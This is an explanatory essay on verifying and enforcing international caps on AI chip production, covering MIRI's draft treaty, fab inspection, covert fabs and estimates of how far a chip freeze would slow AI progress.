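A chip register becomes inaccurate if someone secretly moves a chip. To detect this, inspectors can visit and count the chips, or a server can send each chip a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres from the server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that governments could have such a system working in two to four years. Its weak point is the secret key each chip uses to sign its replies,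 because anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists several ways to monitor and limit fabs, including watching for the construction of new ones and restricting their supplies of EUV machines and silicon wafers. Inspectors could also check that a fab makes only authorised designs, or no more than a set number of chips. If an agreement closed a fab, satellite images and electricity records could confirm that it stayed closed.

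A performance cap would limit how powerful each chip could be, similar to Berglas's proposed ban on faster processors. Such a cap is weak by itself because developers can connect more chips, as Huawei does. Some proposals therefore limit the connections as well. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. Developers could use the group to answer users' questions but could not usefully combine it with thousands of other chips to train a large model.

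A cap on yearly chip output would limit how fast the world's stock of computing power grows. It would have to apply to the total computing power produced instead of the number of chips, or manufacturers would respond by making each chip larger and faster.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre combines several of these ideas in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). Under his plan, the United States, China and any other country with advanced chip factories would negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. AI hardware would report its own use to the agency, which would agree on computing limits with member countries and could lower those limits as algorithms improved. Members would restrict exports of advanced hardware to non-members. The plan would limit how much computing people do with their chips but would not cap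 chip production.

### The draft agreement of 2025

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction. In May 2025, its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) called for an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development if governments ever decided to. Six months later, MIRI published a draft treaty for such a halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task until researchers know how to do so safely, which they think could take decades.

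The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each could veto any decision. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its 2024 model, V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The rules on chips would support these limits.

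| Subject | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Existing chips | Within 120 days, countries move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities |
| Register | Countries list the location, type and number of these chips, and update the list every 90 days |
| New chips | Officials monitor them from the fab to the data centre, including HBM production, testing and packaging |
| Fabs that officials cannot monitor | They stop making AI chips |
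| Moving chips | Owners give 14 days' notice; officials normally approve sales between members and refuse sales to others |
| Selling chipmaking tools | Sales between members need the consent of the whole Executive Council; officials normally refuse sales to others |
| Yearly output | The Executive Council may set a limit |

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore train a modest model, but training a banned one would take years. Most owners of large data centres would keep their chips where they are and admit inspectors. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely.

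Scher and colleagues include an optional cap on output because a country could join the agreement, build up a large supply of chips and then leave, giving others little time to react. The cap would let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but not stockpile. The draft is stricter about chipmaking tools than about chips because a chip is useful for a few years, while a fab can keep making new ones for much longer. If monitoring proved impossible, the fallback would be a ban on all new AI chips, but they prefer monitored production because it preserves more of the benefits of existing AI. They describe the numbers in their draft as best guesses.

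### Checking a limit step by step

Suppose that an agreement allows a fab to deliver 200,000 AI processors a month. The fab makes 216,000 and reports only 192,000. Inspectors could find the difference by comparing records from several companies:

1. *Tool sales.* ASML's records show that the fab has ten EUV machines, enough to process about 15,000 wafers a month at 3 nanometres. The fab cannot plausibly claim or conceal more than that.
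2. *Wafers.* Inspectors count the blank wafers that enter the fab and compare the number with purchase records and machine logs. The fab declares that 8,000 wafers a month are for AI processors and the rest for phone chips.
3. *Designs.* Inspectors compare the photomasks in use with the approved designs, so that the fab cannot pass off AI processors as phone chips.
4. *Yield.* The 8,000 wafers have room for 480,000 processors. The true yield is 45 percent, which gives 216,000 working ones. The fab claims 40 percent, which gives 192,000, and says that it scrapped the other 24,000.
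5. *Memory.* Each finished processor needs, say, six stacks of HBM. The declared output would use 1.15 million stacks, but the memory makers' records show that they delivered 1.3 million. The difference is enough for the 24,000 missing processors.
6. *Delivery.* Every processor that passes its tests gets an entry in the register. Inspectors follow it to a declared data centre and count it again there.

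Inspectors cannot compare all these figures in the same month, because a wafer takes four to six months to become a packaged processor. Packaging also ruins some processors, and the fab could exaggerate that loss too.

The false yield fails in this example because the memory makers are separate companies, usually in another country, and have no reason to support the lie. A Chinese fab could cheat more easily. SMIC could make the processors and CXMT the memory for Huawei, and the Chinese government could tell all three to keep matching false records. Inspectors in China would therefore have to watch the scrap itself. The MIRI draft's rule for chips already in use counts a broken chip as a working one until officials have certified its destruction. Fabs could apply the same rule to the dies they reject.

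Searching vehicles as they leave a chip factory would help much less. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which for thirteen years let inspectors weigh, and sometimes x-ray, large vehicles leaving certain missile plants. A missile has to be moved by a large vehicle, but 24,000 bare dies of the largest size take up about 15 litres and would fit in a suitcase.

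Scher and Thiergart rate creating a chip register and inspecting fabs as highly feasible within a year, meaning they know of no major technical obstacle. They rate tracking materials, components and EUV machines as somewhat harder, taking one to three years. All their ratings assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have little confidence in most of the estimates.

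### Could anyone hide a fab?

Drug laboratories are small and simple, as Branwen pointed out, yet those that refine large quantities of poppy sap or coca leaves still tend to be in lawless areas where cartels protect them. A secret chipmaker would need the newest technology and a very large plant.

*Slowing Moore's Law* gives examples of how large chip fabs are. One Intel fab has 400,000 square feet of cleanrooms, and a fab can contain more than 40 miles of pipes for purified water. To build another, in Arizona, Intel planned to excavate 875,000 cubic yards of earth and use 45,000 tons of steel and about 10.5 million hours of labour. An older fab cited in the essay draws 55 to 65 megawatts, as much as a data centre with about 60,000 H100s. TSMC's newest fabs are larger projects.

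A determined government could conceal some of these signs. Branwen, citing Norwegian experience, writes that building underground can add as little as 25 percent to the cost, and Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers could power a plant of this size without the public grid. The suppliers would be harder to deceive, because the fab would need EUV machines from ASML and regular maintenance. It would also need engineers with rare skills, and others might notice their absence from their usual employers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today and probably will not be able to in the next few years.

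China could come closest to running an undeclared fab, because it could move some of its immersion lithography machines to a secret site before an agreement began. But the fab would have the same low yields as SMIC and no foreign servicing.

A more realistic danger is that a declared fab makes chips it doesn't report. A chipmaker could run extra shifts, as some makers of counterfeit electronics do. If a fab that processes 15,000 wafers a month failed to report 2 percent of them, it would have about 8,000 undeclared processors each month. Sastry and colleagues think fabs are unlikely to make such "ghost chips", but suggest that inspectors could put instruments on the machines and look for undeclared purchases of materials.

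The chips would be difficult to find once they were made. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres by their unusual cooling equipment if they draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. A centre with 1,000 H100s has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. One month's hidden production in the example would therefore fill a data centre near the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect, and its owner could split the chips among several buildings.

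The same difficulty applies to chips that fabs have already delivered. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owner. They think further work would reduce the untraced chips to about a million. Monitoring every fab perfectly would keep the problem from growing but would not find any of those chips, so they consider hidden existing chips the weakest point in an agreement.

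### How far the nuclear comparison holds

These proposals are usually modeled on nuclear controls, which suit chip production better than chip use. The IAEA monitors more than 700 facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals on equipment and material, according to Scher and colleagues. Far fewer plants make leading-edge processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A small group of countries also controls the sale of nuclear equipment, and the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have comparable power over chipmaking tools.

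Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent for inspecting chip factories in Taiwan, which few governments recognise as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for TSMC, so that inspectors could work in its fabs without any government having to settle Taiwan's status.

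The comparison with uranium is weaker for civilian use, because nearly every business depends on chips. Inspectors can also test whether uranium is enriched enough for a bomb, but they can't test whether a chip will be used to train a dangerous model or to serve a hospital, because the chips are identical.

The amount of compute that is dangerous also changes, unlike the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, which is fixed by physics. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given AI capability by two-thirds every year. Any limit would therefore have to fall over time unless governments also restricted research, as the MIRI draft proposes.

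Chip controls have one advantage over controls on plutonium, which remains usable for thousands of years. AI chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner, so a hidden stock loses value unless its owner can add to it. Control of the fabs would therefore become more effective the longer it lasted.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. Most governments can tolerate that record, but Scher and colleagues cannot accept a similar one for AI because they believe a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. On their assumptions, the agreement they propose would have to work much better than the treaty that inspired it.

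### Objections and replies

A cap on chip production would have a large economic cost. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips was more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 and that Nvidia will produce 23 million during the year. If all of those chips go into service, the stock will approach 40 million by the end of the year. If owners needed to replace a fifth of that stock annually, a cap that allowed only replacement would permit just under 8 million H100-equivalents a year, a third of what Nvidia alone makes now. Companies that have invested in rapid growth would lose heavily, and so would patients and businesses that might have benefited from better AI.

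Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would hurt industry and financial markets, but they say that people could keep using existing AI models and that officials could exempt safe projects, such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Buyers of other electronics might gain, since AI chips now compete with phone chips and ordinary memory for factory space. The policy would still be expensive, and whether it is worthwhile depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify it, though someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would reasonably disagree.

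A cap on AI chips also needs a definition of an AI chip. Scher and colleagues say inspectors could recognise current ones by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI. The memory test is already unreliable, because Huawei's Ascend 950PR probably uses a different kind of memory. Nvidia has repeatedly redesigned chips to stay below American thresholds, and manufacturers would do the same under a worldwide cap. A broader definition would catch more of these redesigned chips, but it would also cover more gaming chips. The MIRI draft partly avoids the problem of definition by measuring the computing power of a whole cluster, whatever its chips are called. That works for data centres but not at the fab, where an inspector has to classify each design before anyone has built a cluster.

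Critics fear that governments would abuse the power to decide who gets computing power. Sastry and colleagues warn that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a chip register, and propose exempting small users to protect privacy. They also point out that governments already track many transactions. American businesses, for example, must report cash payments over $10,000.

Counting chips at a fab barely intrudes on private life. The greater dangers come from other parts of the MIRI plan, which would let officials monitor training runs, interview researchers and forbid some research. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave one to ten people with unrivalled power. This argument is strong if superintelligence is near. It will not reassure people who distrust the American or Chinese government,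 since the two governments would run the agreement and a cap on supply would give them valuable permits to hand out.

The plan would fail if either the United States or China refused. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without binding anyone else, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up.

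China has good reason to refuse a simple freeze, because the United States has most of the world's AI compute and equal limits on growth would preserve that imbalance. The United States would have to admit Chinese inspectors to its most valuable data centres and give up the chance to extend its lead. Under the draft, each country would get a veto and assurance that the other had stopped too. A larger share of new chips might make the deal more attractive to China, but American politicians would find that very hard to accept.

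Scher and Thiergart note that export controls concentrate compute in fewer countries, which makes an agreement to cap or monitor chip production easier to reach because fewer governments have to take part. But the controls also make an agreement harder to reach by pushing China to build a separate supply chain, where inspectors would have fewer independent records to compare.

### Where governments and companies stood in late 2026

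At the end of 2026, governments in the United States, Europe and Asia were paying for more chip production. China's reported 2030 target for advanced chip capacity was roughly eleven times the highest estimate of its capacity at the end of 2025.

AI companies also wanted more chips than the industry could make, although some of their leaders acknowledge the danger. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that something would go "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. They think such companies face a collective action problem, in which each expects its rivals to continue if it stops.

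Public support for halting advanced AI development had grown by then, though not for limits on chips in particular. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement lacks political support and suggest reaching it in stages, starting with transparency between governments.

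A register could develop from the American checks on foreign foundries, since TSMC already collects some of the information a register would need. But those checks serve an American policy against China, and the Chinese government would have to trust the resulting records before it accepted a worldwide limit based on them.

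## How much a limit on chip supply would slow AI

A worldwide limit on chip production would slow AI progress but not stop it. Existing chips would stay in use, fabs would keep making more, and researchers would keep finding methods that need less compute. If the amount of compute stopped growing, progress that now takes a year would probably take two or three, though one and a half or five years are also possible. The range is wide because nobody knows how fast AI methods are improving, or how much that improvement depends on having more chips.

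### More chips, better chips and more spending

Branwen wanted to delay brain emulation by slowing Moore's law, but better chips now account for only part of the growth in AI compute. The average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, after inflation, according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. The computing power sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, so spending must be growing about 1.7-fold. That fits the same data's spending totals of $120 billion for 2024 and $196 billion for 2025.

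The same growth can also be split into growth in the number of chips and growth in performance per chip. Epoch AI estimates that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, so the number of chips must be growing about 1.56-fold a year. Spending grows slightly faster than the number of chips because the average cost per chip is rising.

2.5 = 1.56 (more chips) × 1.6 (better chips)
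2.5 = 1.68 (more spending) × 1.49 (more performance per dollar)

These figures cover different periods, so the split is rough. Chips also improve in bursts. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Moore's law accounts for only part of the 1.6; better architecture and less precise arithmetic also contribute. The table shows how much computing power fabs would produce in a year under different restrictions, assuming that smaller transistors account for half of the improvement in each chip.

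| What happens | Yearly output after three years (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 15.6 |
| Transistors stop shrinking | 7.7 |
| The number of chips stays constant | 4.1 |
| Chips stop improving in any way | 3.8 |
| Total computing power produced stays constant | 1.0 |

A cap on total chip output has a much larger effect than a halt to Moore's law. Moore's law may matter more in the future, as the gains from less precise arithmetic run out.

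The leading developers depend even more on spending. Since 2020, the compute they use to train their language models has grown fivefold a year and the cost of training 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The remaining factor of 1.4 comes from getting more compute per dollar. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 systems, attributes the growth in training compute mainly to larger supercomputers. The biggest contain more than 100,000 AI chips and cost billions of dollars.

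### Freezing production

Suppose the world's stock of compute, S, has grown by a factor of g in the past year. It was S/g a year ago, so fabs added S(1 − 1/g). If they add the same amount every year for n years and no chips retire, the stock will be

S(1 + n(1 − 1/g)) instead of S·gⁿ

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that this stock had tripled during the year. That means about 13.3 million were added in 2025, so freezing annual sales at that level would still add 13.3 million a year.

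| End of year | Stock keeps tripling | Production frozen | Production frozen, a fifth of chips retire each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60 million | 33 million | 29 million |
| 2027 | 180 million | 47 million | 37 million |
| 2028 | 540 million | 60 million | 43 million |

Three years of frozen production would therefore add as many chips as one year of tripling, and ten years would add fewer than two years of tripling. Epoch AI thinks retirements have little effect on the stock now because new chips greatly outnumber old ones. Retirements would matter more under a freeze. If a fifth of the chips were retired each year, the stock would level off at about 67 million.

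A freeze that began at the end of 2026 would start from a larger stock, perhaps 50 million counting all chipmakers, but the proportions would be similar. The base period used to set the limit would matter more. If the stock triples in a year of steady growth, production in the last quarter is 44 percent above the year's quarterly average. Chipmakers would ask governments to freeze production at the last quarter's rate, and might rush to increase that rate before the rule began.

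The chip stock may not keep tripling even without a freeze. Epoch AI expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's output, and doubts that it can keep growing so fast unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. If spending stayed at its 2025 level and chips kept improving by 49 percent a year, the stock would reach about 114 million by the end of 2028. A freeze would then cut the stock by roughly half, compared with almost nine tenths if the tripling had continued.

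A freeze might also take some time to affect the largest developers. OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Much of the rest went to smaller developers and to other uses, such as choosing what people see on social media. If a developer with 10 percent of the world's stock kept quadrupling its compute every year, as OpenAI did through 2025, it would need 24 percent of the stock after one year of a freeze, 69 percent after two, and more than the entire stock after three.

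To get that much, it would have to outbid nearly everyone else. The leading AI companies are already increasing their spending faster than the overall market. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A cap on production alone could therefore take chips from hospitals, universities and small companies before it slowed the most advanced AI. Governments that wanted to slow the leading companies first would also have to control who gets the chips.

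### Progress with a fixed amount of compute

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute developers need each year to train a model of a given ability. They multiply the actual training compute by this gain to get *effective compute*, the amount that older methods would have needed for the same result. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. If training compute stopped growing, effective compute would grow only threefold, and a year's progress at the old rate would take

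ln 15 / ln 3 ≈ 2.5 years

If algorithms improve sixfold a year, they alone would take ln 30 / ln 6, or about 1.9 years, to raise effective compute thirtyfold. This calculation treats every doubling of effective compute as the same amount of progress. It also assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast without extra compute.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several of them. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, using data from 2012 to 2023. In December 2025, Ho and different co-authors estimated a sixfold fall a year with their main method, and 10-fold and 20-fold with two others. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts the fall at about 3.5-fold a year.

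The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it looks at the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far, and measures how quickly the compute needed fell. The median was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Taking other evidence into account, the paper forecasts about 20-fold for the following year.

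| Estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Range | Time for a year's progress if training compute stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 2.5 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 | 2.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 1.9 years |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, overall expectation | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 1.5 years |
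| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | – | 1.4 years |

The results in the last column vary much less than the estimates used to calculate them. Holding compute constant would slow AI by more than a quarter even with 60-fold progress. With twofold progress, the low end of most of the ranges, a year's AI progress would take 3.3 years.

The evidence behind all these figures is thin. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, so a few models can distort the result. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that implies a 240-million-fold improvement per year. Developers may also tune their models to do well on the tests that researchers use. Epoch AI's review covers some papers that its own author helped write, and the author admits that one of them wrongly assumed all companies had equally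 good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than that paper's estimate.

High estimates also tend to measure how little compute a developer needs to catch up. One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's answers. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities for 3 percent of the training compute. But someone has to train the larger model first, so the lower estimates are a better guide to how fast the most advanced AI would improve under a chip limit. The higher estimates matter more for enforcement, because they suggest how soon a small undeclared cluster could match today's best models.

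### Does algorithmic progress depend on compute?

Some improvements help large models much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper described by Epoch AI, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The newer methods made training 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. If that trend continued to 10^23 operations, training would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. Most of this gain came from two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

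If this is right, much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas came from using a few old ones at larger scale. But the researchers had little compute and never trained a model with more than 10^18 operations, so their largest figure extrapolates the trend to 100,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise reports a 10- to 50-fold gain from the transformer at large scale, and almost no gain in training from another well-known change, multi-query attention.

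Researchers also need compute to find out which ideas work. A researcher who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 said that many changes look good in small tests but fail in large ones. A company with a fixed number of chips would have to choose between training its next model and running the experiments that would improve the one after it.

Improving data may depend less on compute. Developers now filter their training data carefully, pay experts to write examples and use existing models to generate more. One Epoch AI writer thinks this accounts for a large part of recent progress, and notes that models improved over the previous year although training compute grew little. Chinese developers' short lag behind the American leaders is weaker evidence for the same view.

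If half of the threefold yearly improvement (measured in logarithms) depended on growing compute, a freeze would reduce it to 1.7-fold, and a year's progress at the current pace would take almost five years instead of 2.5. There is fairly strong evidence that some of the improvement depends on growing compute, but nobody has measured this in models as large as today's. The times in the table are therefore more likely to be too short than too long, provided people still do most of the research.

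### A forecast of task lengths

Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute. They forecast AI's *time horizon*, a measure developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. Their argument has four steps:

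1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective training compute.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute. New ideas may get harder to find, so in the long run algorithms improve only as fast as the growth of compute for experiments allows.
3. Companies divide their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions.
4. Time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so one growth rate must be a fixed multiple of the other.

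If compute grew half as fast, time horizons would therefore also grow half as fast, doubling every fourteen months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers used nearly the same methods to build models of different sizes. Time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute across a roughly 10,000-fold range, and the pattern was similar in both families. The gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models, perhaps because developers had not given them proportionally more data. Whitfill and colleagues call this limited evidence because it covers only two families.

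The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, which imply that growth will slow from about 2028. AI then reaches a time horizon of one month, with a 50 percent success rate, in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. Longer tasks and higher reliability come later, so more of the progress towards them falls in the period of slow growth. METR has since measured faster growth than the earlier trend, in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, so the dates may be too late. The forecast still shows how a slowdown in compute could produce a much longer delay.

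Compute would grow far more slowly under a production freeze than in OpenAI's projections. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues use, OpenAI's compute and the time horizons of its models grew at nearly the same rate. If OpenAI kept its share of the total stock under the freeze, its compute would triple in three years. Its models' time horizon would also roughly triple, compared with 35-fold growth at the old rate. This estimate probably exaggerates the slowdown, because Whitfill and colleagues' formula describes the long run. In the first years of a freeze, algorithms would still benefit from earlier growth in compute.

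METR's own researchers expected a smaller effect. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they predicted that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat" and that companies would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues leave this response out of their main model because they treat compute, not researchers, as the main constraint. If researchers matter more than Whitfill and colleagues assume, companies short of chips could compensate by hiring more of them.

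### Hardware overhang

A common objection to pausing AI is that it would create a hardware overhang, a stock of compute so large that ending the pause, or finding a new method, could cause a sudden jump in capability. Society would then have less time to adapt than if AI had improved gradually. The objection applies most clearly to a ban on training that leaves chip production alone. If the stock of chips kept tripling every year during a three-year ban, developers would return to 27 times as many. If annual production were frozen at its current level, they would return to three times as many. A limit on chips would also leave less computing power available for brain emulation when the first complete brain map is finished.

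Algorithms could keep improving under a limit on chips. If their efficiency tripled each year, they would be 27 times as efficient after three years, and developers would already be using them on the chips they had. The danger would come if new chips arrived quickly once the limit was eased, because developers could then apply years of improved methods on a much larger scale. If the limit had also stopped the construction of fabs, chip supply would grow gradually, because new fabs take years to build. If companies had finished new fabs and left them idle, output could rise within months. A government worried about a jump would therefore do better to limit fabs and their tools as well as chips, and to raise the limit in small steps.

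Some overhang already exists. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of roughly 16 million in operation. A government that seized them all could give a single project more than nine times as much compute as OpenAI had. A developer whose compute grew fivefold a year would normally need about 1.4 years to grow that much. In practice the project would get less, because the chips are spread across many data centres without fast links between them. A limit on new chips would make such a seizure more tempting, since a project could no longer grow by buying from the fabs.

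The objection that better algorithms would offset a limit on chips is more serious over the decades that Barnett and Scher think a halt might have to last. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, each chip would be about 59,000 times as useful for training after ten years. A limit on chips alone could give governments several extra years to prepare, but it could not hold AI at a fixed level.

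### When AI does the research

AI systems now help to improve AI, which could make a limit on chips less effective. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents (AI systems that write and test software) roughly every month. To cancel the effect of a freeze on training compute, this help would have to raise algorithmic progress from threefold to 15-fold a year, which means research would have to go 2.5 times as fast. If algorithms already improve sixfold a year, research would have to go 1.9 times as fast.

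AI systems that do research need chips, so a freeze would also limit how many of them a company could run. But chips are improving faster at running AI agents than their arithmetic speed suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, because running agents also depends on memory and on the links between chips. A cap that counted only arithmetic operations would not account for this difference.

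If AI could do all the research, progress might speed itself up, because better software would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would improve the software again. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models this for a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The model assumes that compute and software each contributed half of recent progress, so freezing compute today would halve the pace of progress. After full automation, the study suggests, software alone might produce several years' worth of progress in a single year.

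If doubling all the research done so far more than doubles the efficiency of AI, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, but if it less than doubles efficiency, progress slows down. Existing estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. According to Epoch AI's review, most of them overstate the effect of research because they ignore gains from training larger models. The review considers a shortage of compute likely to prevent an explosion, but still gives about a 15 percent chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within one year.

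Whitfill and colleagues exclude the possibility of an intelligence explosion, so their forecast holds only until one begins. METR's researchers thought that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. If compute proved to be a weak constraint, limiting fabs would be a poor way to slow progress after that. Data centres would still be full of chips, and governments would have to restrict how people used those chips.
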